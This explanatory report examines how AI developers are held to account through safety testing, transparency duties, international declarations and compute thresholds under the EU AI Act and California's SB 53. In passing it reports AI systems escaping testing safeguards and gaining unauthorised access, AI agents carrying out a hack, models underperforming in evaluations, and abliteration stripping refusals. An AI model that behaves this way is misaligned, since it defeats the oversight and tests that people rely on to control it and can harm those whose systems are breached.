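# Holding AI developers to account: safety testing, training data and transparency under voluntary and binding rules

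## What accountability means for an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains an AI model and releases it; European Union law uses the word "provider". Accountability means that a developer must explain and justify its conduct to someone who can judge it, and that it may face consequences. Since 2023 governments have pressed developers to accept this in several areas: testing their models for danger, disclosing the data used to train them, and reporting openly on safety. Developers have voluntarily promised to meet some of these demands, and others are law. Most of the demands concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products. The strictest concern frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time.

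### What only the developers know

Few organisations can train such models. Of the 95 notable models that the research group Epoch AI catalogued for 2025, companies produced 87 and universities one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch picks its models by hand, so the figures show a pattern rather than a complete count. Cost explains much of the pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that this cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that price, a university that doubts a company's account of its model cannot train a second copy to check.

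Of the 95 models Stanford HAI examined, developers released 45 through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's own computers. An outsider can study the replies but cannot inspect the model itself. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold the size of the training dataset, the length of training and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, put the average at 40, down from 58 a year earlier. The index added indicators and companies between the two editions, so some of the fall may come from a harder test. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

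Developers also know which safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that developers have legitimate reasons not to disclose training data, such as trade secrets, competition and the security of the model. Withholding this information can also hide the use of unlicensed work. Leading companies run internal systems that are more capable than anything they sell, and outsiders cannot query them.

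Expertise also affects accountability. SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency by frontier developers, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. One reason, according to *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is that the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. Anyone judging a developer therefore starts from facts the developer has supplied.

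### The four parts of accountability

The definition at the head of this section goes back to Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration who was writing about European government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he described accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible. They can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and they can come from a different body than the one that judged, as when parliament acts on a failing that an ombudsman exposed.

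Bovens also distinguished accountability from transparency. Many AI developers publish a system card with each new release, a public report on the model's abilities, limits and test results. Publishing the card is a form of transparency. It becomes part of an accountability relation only when a particular body is entitled to ask what the card left out and the company has to answer.

Later writers gave more weight to the yardstick. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists five elements: an actor, a forum, standards, a process for giving the account, and implications. The relation holds, on this view, only when all five are present. A definition by Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, likewise puts the setting of standards beside the establishing of facts and the power to sanction. If the actor is always a developer, four parts remain:

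- a standard that the developer should meet
- an account of what it did
- someone who judges the account against the standard
- a consequence if the developer falls short

A dispute from February 2026 shows what happens when there is no judge to decide whether a developer has kept its commitments. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity capability "High", making it the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI's safety framework, a published document on how it tests for severe risks and how it will respond to them, prescribes safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks such policies, said that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had broken both its framework and SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread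 the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model can also act autonomously over long stretches. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an analysis written for the Midas Project, the company says it has no robust way to measure that ability.

This case had a standard, though a loosely worded one, and an account, in the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. The law also provided for a penalty. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, explains that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. But nobody had the authority to decide before release which reading of the framework was right, so OpenAI's reading governed the release. Gallagher writes for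 a party to the dispute, but her point about the lack of a judge holds whichever side read the text correctly. A court could still rule on the dispute, long after customers have the model.

### The checkable duty

Much of that quarrel was about wording, which the people who draft promises and laws can improve. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on eight promises made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The promises gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers had to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text. Even then, two fair-minded graders could easily disagree about whether a company will "empower" its trust and safety teams, which is one of the indicators. Companies had also mostly not promised to publish proof, so a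 score of zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had done the work without disclosing it.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommended that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion, that it fit the particular companies it addresses, and that the public be able to verify it. A binding rule also needs timing and a penalty. Adding these produces a checkable duty with six elements: who must act, what they must do, when the duty applies, the deadline, the evidence that the developer has complied, and the consequence if it has not. The table applies these elements to a familiar promise, "We will test our models thoroughly". The numbers are only examples.

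| Element | In the vague promise | In a checkable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "We" | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What | "Test thoroughly" | Test whether the model can give expert-level help in making a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human direction |
| When it applies | Not stated | Before each release of a new or substantially modified model, and before staff first use it for anything except testing |
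| Deadline | None | The results reach the supervisory authority 14 days before that release or first use |
| Evidence | None | The test procedures, the full results and a signed list of what the tests left out, with a public summary on the day of release |
| Consequence | None | A fine for each violation, and no release or internal use until the authority has the results |

Parts of this are already law. According to the law firm O'Melveny's summary, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report each time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include information on the model's capabilities and intended uses, and large frontier developers must add a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. According to Skadden, the statute sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more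 than $1 billion in property damage, through listed routes such as help with a weapon of mass destruction. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", which leaves room for judgement.

The third row mentions staff because a duty that begins at release does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and the most capable models are used that way for some time.

Precise wording in a law can quickly go out of date. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thresholds based on training computation may already be becoming less effective, because developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, says SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing methods, since the technology moves too fast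 for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not set technical standards, but thinks the record shows the problems with letting companies write their own. One option is to set out the six elements in the law and leave the list of tests and the thresholds to a document that an authority can revise.

Compliance with even a well-drafted testing and reporting duty proves only that a developer ran certain tests and handed over the results, not that the tests were good. Experiments have shown models performing worse in an evaluation than elsewhere, and results on standard tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use.

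### From company policy to treaty

The same duty can bind a developer loosely or tightly, depending on who adopts it and who can enforce it. The loosest form is a company's own policy, which the company can rewrite when it likes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks in December 2025.

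In a public pledge, a company makes a promise to governments or the public, and breaking it may do some damage to the company's reputation. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes the commitments as "voluntary". A code backed by law is firmer. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in 2025. No company has to sign it, but signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. A statute such as the AI Act or SB 53 applies to every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees, and gives an authority the power to enforce it.

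A treaty binds states, so it can be weaker than a statute for holding developers to account. According to the Council of Europe (2026), its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, with 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. Eunews reported that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and takes effect after a further three-month wait. The EU's ratification on 15 May 2026 counts towards the five but not the three. Each party also chooses how to apply the treaty to private companies, so developers under the same treaty could face quite different duties. In declarations recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU undertakes to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors through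 the AI Act, while Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures".

The labels can also mislead because a voluntary document becomes legally binding when a law requires companies to follow what they have published, as SB 53 does with large developers' safety frameworks. That gives companies a reason to publish less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law and kept its detailed commitments in a policy that remained voluntary.

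A binding law may not apply when people expect it to. A hack by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026 fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. In November, however, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The complaint, announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

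International demands on developers mostly come from forums that have no direct power over companies. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, can write a code of conduct and invite companies to report on how they follow it. Many companies do so under its Hiroshima AI Process, but the G7 cannot punish one that does not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, can set common definitions and publish companies' answers to a questionnaire, but it cannot compel them to answer. The leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and other large economies, can make political commitments, but the G20 has no inspectors or court. The UN General Assembly can get nearly every state to discuss one text and can start treaty negotiations, though its resolutions do not bind companies. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, can get developers to sign commitments directly,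 as the Seoul summit did, but cannot enforce them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, can draw up a binding treaty but relies on the states that ratify it to impose duties on companies. The declarations of 2026 therefore bind a developer only where a state turns them into law.

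## What international declarations ask of AI companies

Since 2023, six main international texts have set out how AI developers should behave. Governments wrote some, companies signed others, and a British foundation drafted the latest. No developer faces a legal penalty under any of them, but later drafters build on earlier texts, and a company that has signed a promise will find it harder to object when a law repeats it. How far regulators and critics can use such a promise depends on its wording.

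### Hiroshima, Seoul and New Delhi

The G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct of October 2023 lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, report publicly on what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents and invest in security. The eleventh action encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data and to adopt safeguards that respect privacy and intellectual property, including copyrighted material. Each developer chooses its own safeguards, and the code does not require it to name its data sources or obtain a licence. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow the code.

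In May 2024, sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Because each company set its own thresholds, two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different levels of risk.

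At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, developers agreed to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, which could help governments study its effect on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve the evaluation of models in more languages and local settings. These commitments have little to do with dangerous capabilities, which became the main subject of the texts that followed in the autumn.

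### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

National leaders published the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. Its opening refers to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders then make three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
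- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, strengthen transparency, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

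Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21, which is the total if Finland is counted twice. The Call stayed open to other leaders. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc wrote.

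The Call's demand for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, none of which signed it. A developer can order its own staff to test every model before release, but only governments can make testing a legal duty. The Call's demand to governments covers standards, incident reports and expertise, but does not mention a law on testing. A leader could therefore sign the Call without promising to make any test compulsory in their own country.

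### Who signed the Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Declaration, which the French government calls the Paris Call. Developers signed this one alongside states. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy from the following day, names nine of each:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
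- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

Other copies of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the meeting, lists only six states, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. It also lists ten companies, the tenth being the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation LawZero. The Canadian page describes the declaration as open to new endorsements.

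The text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies slightly between copies. In the Canadian copy, the signatories want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée and Dutch copies add "verification" to that list. The word appears only in the preamble, and no clause specifies who would verify what.

The Paris list includes three important powers that were missing from the Call seven weeks earlier: the UK, France and Japan. It does not include Germany, which had signed the Call. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign either, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Alibaba, Amazon and Nvidia are also absent. Of the three companies that released the most notable models in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, only OpenAI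 signed.

The declaration addresses its company clauses to "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories left undefined. Some of the companies that signed could reasonably argue that these clauses do not apply to them. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, Synthesia makes video avatars, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting models built by others.

### The company clauses against the six elements

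The table compares the Paris Declaration's main clauses on companies with the six elements of a checkable duty. The first five rows come from the passage on developers of frontier models. The last four come from promises that companies made jointly with the other parties.

| Clause | Who | What | When it applies | Deadline | Evidence | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers of frontier models | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Not stated | None | The disclosure itself, in no set form | None |
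| Outside evaluation | The same | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | None | None | None |
| Shutdown | The same | Put in place mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control" | At all times, including training and internal use | None | None | None |
| Removal of safeguards | The same | Acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it | Not stated | None | None | None |
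| Internal governance | The same | Work on a clear structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight | Not stated | None | None | None |
| Common framework | Policymakers, researchers and developers | Establish a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Not stated | None | None | None |
| Safety standards | "We" | Ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Throughout a model's life, once such standards exist | None | Independent third-party evaluation | None |
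| Evaluation results | "We" | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | After evaluations, with no timing given | None | The published findings | None |
| Incidents | Policymakers, researchers and developers | Share information, report and give early warning | Serious incidents and warning signs, undefined | None | None | None |

The deadline and consequence columns are empty, and only three rows include anything an outsider could look at. The "what" column is better, with several entries that would serve as the core of a real duty.

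The declaration's wording commits developers to more on some points than on others. They "commit" to disclosure, to supporting outside evaluation and to shutdown mechanisms, so a company that did nothing about any of these would have broken its word. They "are committed to working on" a clear governance structure, a promise they could keep without ever finishing one. The clause on removing a model's safeguards requires no action beyond signing, because developers only "acknowledge" the risk that someone will do this. The declaration mentions abliteration, a technique that edits a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

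Developers "recognize the importance that internal governance must mandate" continuous risk management, real-time monitoring, rigorous red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) and reporting lines that protect internal researchers. Despite the word "must", this sentence obliges nobody, because the companies agree only that these measures are important. Without the words "recognize the importance that", it would be the most demanding passage in the document. Governments likewise "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, a matter that could cost companies money.

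Qualifiers also limit the clause on outside evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Some of this is reasonable, since a full outside evaluation of every minor update would use up scarce experts for little benefit, and laws often require measures to be proportionate. But the declaration lets the company decide what is proportionate, whereas under a law a regulator or court can overrule the company. The reference to existing practices is looser still, because a developer that has never let outsiders examine its models could describe that as its existing practice. When Macron announced the declaration, he said that everyone had made commitments on better "independent and public" evaluation of the most advanced models, which is much firmer than what the developers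 signed.

### The shutdown promise

The most concrete company promise is about shutdown. It covers training and internal use as well as released models, and is not qualified by "where appropriate". It is, however, limited by the phrase "within their control". When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy, and the developer cannot stop them. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both publish weights for some of their models. The promise does not cover copies run by others, and probably could not.

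A larger gap is that nobody promised to use the mechanism. A company could build a working off switch, leave a dangerous model running and still comply. The examples given are "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", so a company might also argue that limiting what a model can access is enough.

An authority could check a version like this one, whose figures are only examples. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must be able to halt every copy on computers it controls within one hour, including copies that only its own staff use. It must demonstrate this in a yearly drill that an outside observer attends, starting by 1 July 2027, and send the record to its national authority within 14 days. If it fails or misses the drill, it may not start another training run of that size until it passes.

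That wording requires no new science, though an hour may be too short or too long. The signatories would find it much harder to agree on when a company must use the switch, because they would first have to agree on how much risk is too much. As Stanciuc reported, the Paris Declaration contains no shared risk limits. At Seoul, the companies at least promised to set their own.

### Whether a quick, broad text is worth having

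The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks enforceable requirements. The table makes that hard to dispute, so the declaration's defenders have to argue that such requirements can be added later.

The signatories write that frontier models cross borders, that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, and that there is an "urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results". Macron similarly argued that AI is advancing very fast, that the participants agree about the danger, and that they have to act together. A declaration needs no ratification, and companies can sign it alongside governments, which they cannot do with a treaty. Three more states joined the published list within about a day. The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, which the governments and companies can start on without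 waiting for a legislature to act.

The argument about speed is strongest for incident reporting. Governments and companies can start warning each other about attacks and failures before they agree on exact definitions, and early warnings are useful even when reporting is incomplete. The argument is weaker for outside evaluation, where a vague promise lets a reluctant company delay. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not join despite the soft wording. OpenAI and Anthropic might also have stayed out if the text had been stricter, but there is no way to know.

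The text has no dates, and speed does not explain that either. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force has set deadlines for four of the promises developers made to it in September 2026. Companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluation partnerships by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. The consequences of missing a deadline are unknown, but dates are easy to include and let anyone see which companies are late.

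The clause on safety standards may turn out to be the most useful one. It commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised, but sets no standards of its own. Once an authority adopts a standard, it can remind a company that it has already promised to comply, under the authority's oversight and with third-party evaluation. The word "competent" is the weak point, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies and the United States did not sign. They could dispute whether a French or Canadian standard was the kind they had in mind.

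### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest and most general text is a set of ten principles that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published on 4 December 2026. In September, King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. They included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). The foundation then developed the principles in confidential talks with the participants.

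Four of the headings listed in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) apply most directly to developers. They call for caution with the most advanced models, accountability from anyone who has power over AI, human accountability "where stakes are ultimate", and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design".

The other principles describe AI as an engine of human progress and call for it to serve people and the environment. They extend to the physical world, call for benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and encourage the use of AI to create fulfilling work and widen education. Under the guidelines, developers must also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

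Each principle comes with practical implications, some more specific than its heading. People affected by very serious decisions in which AI plays a part, for example about health, justice, education or security, should be able to ask a human to reconsider, according to a Politico report relayed by Thesis9. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. These demands fall mainly on the armies, courts and hospitals that use AI, so a developer could honour them and still release an untested model.

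It is unclear whether any company has promised to follow the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to people from these companies and Amazon as participants who contributed to the work, and Faisal reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company would "welcome" the principles, which is not a commitment to follow them. Without signatures, Google could respond to an accusation that it broke the principles by saying it only attended the meetings.

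The foundation says it wanted to offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Thesis9 sees some practical value in that, because campaigners and regulators can quote the principles back at a company that builds a manipulative product for children. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed the text. But he told the BBC, as reported by Thesis9, that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot go on as though they alone decide what happens. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now have to put the principles into practice, which includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life. A duty must specify this to be checkable, but the text leaves it open.

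The three texts of late 2026 became vaguer as more of the leading developers took part. Governments wrote the Call without company signatures and used the word "mandatory". OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the Paris text, which used the phrase "where appropriate". Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Amazon also took part in the Dumfries text, and its headings don't instruct any named party. Because the three documents had different purposes, they cannot prove that the companies weakened the wording, but anyone drafting an agreement for developers to sign should expect pressure to make it vaguer.

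### Training data and other gaps

The subjects covered have also shifted. The Hiroshima Code, the Seoul commitments, the Call and the Paris Declaration all cover testing. Incident reporting appears in the Hiroshima Code and grew more prominent in 2026. The Paris signatories want to share information on cyber incidents, "AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm, so near misses could count. But they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". In the same part of the declaration, governments firmly promise whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without retaliation, but the companies that employ the whistleblowers did not make this promise.

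Training data has almost disappeared from the declarations. The Paris Declaration contains nothing on what data developers use, where they get it or whether they respect copyright. The word "training" occurs once, in the shutdown clause. Data is also missing from the three demands in the Call and from the ten Dumfries headings. This is probably because leaders were reacting to AI systems that had escaped from tests and broken into other people's computers, which made copyright disputes look less urgent.

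The omission also makes safety testing harder. How much a user can learn from a model about making a pathogen depends partly on the texts its developer trained it on, and an evaluator who knows what those texts were has a better idea of what to test for. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration helps authors and publishers find out whether a company trained a model on their books, and the Hiroshima Code only encourages companies to respect their rights.

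## Safety testing: which models, which tests, and what a result triggers

Four of the six international texts call for developers to test their models, but none sets a numerical threshold for which models to test. A law needs a threshold, or some other way to distinguish a system that could help someone build a weapon from a program that sorts photographs. Legislators in the EU and California chose training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They write these figures as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

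### The thresholds in force

| Threshold | Source | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ operations | EU guidelines on the AI Act | A model that generates language, or makes images or video from text, normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider has duties on documentation, copyright and training data |
| More than 10²⁵ operations | AI Act, Article 51 | The law presumes systemic risk. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
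| More than 10²⁶ operations | SB 53 | The model is a "frontier model", and its developer must publish a transparency report when deploying it |
| More than 10²⁶ operations, and company revenue above $500 million in the previous year | SB 53 | The developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk |

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives the figure as 10²⁵. The figures for SB 53 come from the law as enacted in 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, also based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

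Legislators use computation as a proxy for what a model can do. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the act's explanation of the threshold, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Computation is a practical measure because a company can work it out before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a provider must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will pass it.

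### Estimating a training run

The European Commission (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models give a simple formula for many language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training computation, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter afterwards.

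If a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the training compute is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is more than twice the EU threshold but less than a quarter of California's, so the company would have to safety-test the model for the Commission but would have no obligations to California for it.

The guidelines also allow a company to make the estimate from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second run at 40% of that speed for 70 days, the result is again about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector with the data centre's records could compare the two estimates, and a large gap would need explaining.

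The formula fits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many large models use only a fraction. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. This is the correct figure because the law counts operations that took place. An outsider who knew only the model's total size would put the full trillion into the formula, get 1.8 × 10²⁶, and wrongly place the model above both thresholds.

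Companies and regulators also have to agree on what counts as training. If a company generates 100 private examples with a model and keeps the best ten for training, the guidelines count the computation used to generate all 100. They exclude computation used for safety tests, failed experiments and training the "parent" model in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, plus any used by the parent to generate private training data. The distilled model could stay under the threshold even if its parent was far above it, while keeping much of the parent's ability.

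Estimates may also be off by 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But the guidelines tell companies to document their assumptions, so an authority that asks for the calculations can at least see how a company reached an estimate that keeps it below the threshold.

### Frontier models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

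Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, so releasing it does not trigger the transparency report. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but a statute is meant to avoid relying on voluntary disclosure. IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face outside regulation.

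Kaplan's statement does not mean that Anthropic as a whole falls outside the law's scope. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. McCandlish expects that a threshold of 10²⁵, the EU's figure, would cover more Claude models, which suggests that some fall between the two thresholds, though nobody outside the company can say how many.

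Other developers seem to use far more computation. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. If that is right, companies near the frontier differ by a factor of nine or more in computation per model. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

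As training methods improve, models of a given ability will keep falling below any fixed compute threshold. If the computation needed for that ability fell to a third each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would be matched in two years by one that takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and in three years by one well below the EU threshold. Under the AI Act, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with such changes.

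Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10²⁵ threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some of the most important models are much closer to the proposed threshold. Sacks's concern about small companies is fair, but Anthropic's proposal would meet most of it because it covers only large developers.

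Efficient training also complicates international verification. Several proposals for agreements between states rely on monitoring the few data centres big enough to train a dangerous model. As backslashN argues, this becomes harder if much smaller clusters can train one.

### Capability, company size and designation

The AI Act's underlying criterion is "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Measuring these directly would catch an efficient model that a computation threshold misses, but it would require testing the model before knowing whether its developer is obliged to test it. An authority could use a short set of standard tasks as a first screen, though a company that knew the tasks could make its model score just below the cutoff.

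In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested pretraining loss as another measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ a good deal in what they can do for an attacker.

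Company size is much easier to check because accountants already certify revenue. But a new laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything, and under SB 53 it would avoid the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. A government laboratory might never reach that threshold because it might never have revenue.

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the dataset among the criteria, which also include the number of users and the tools a model can operate. The weakness is that officials first have to know the model exists and what it can do.

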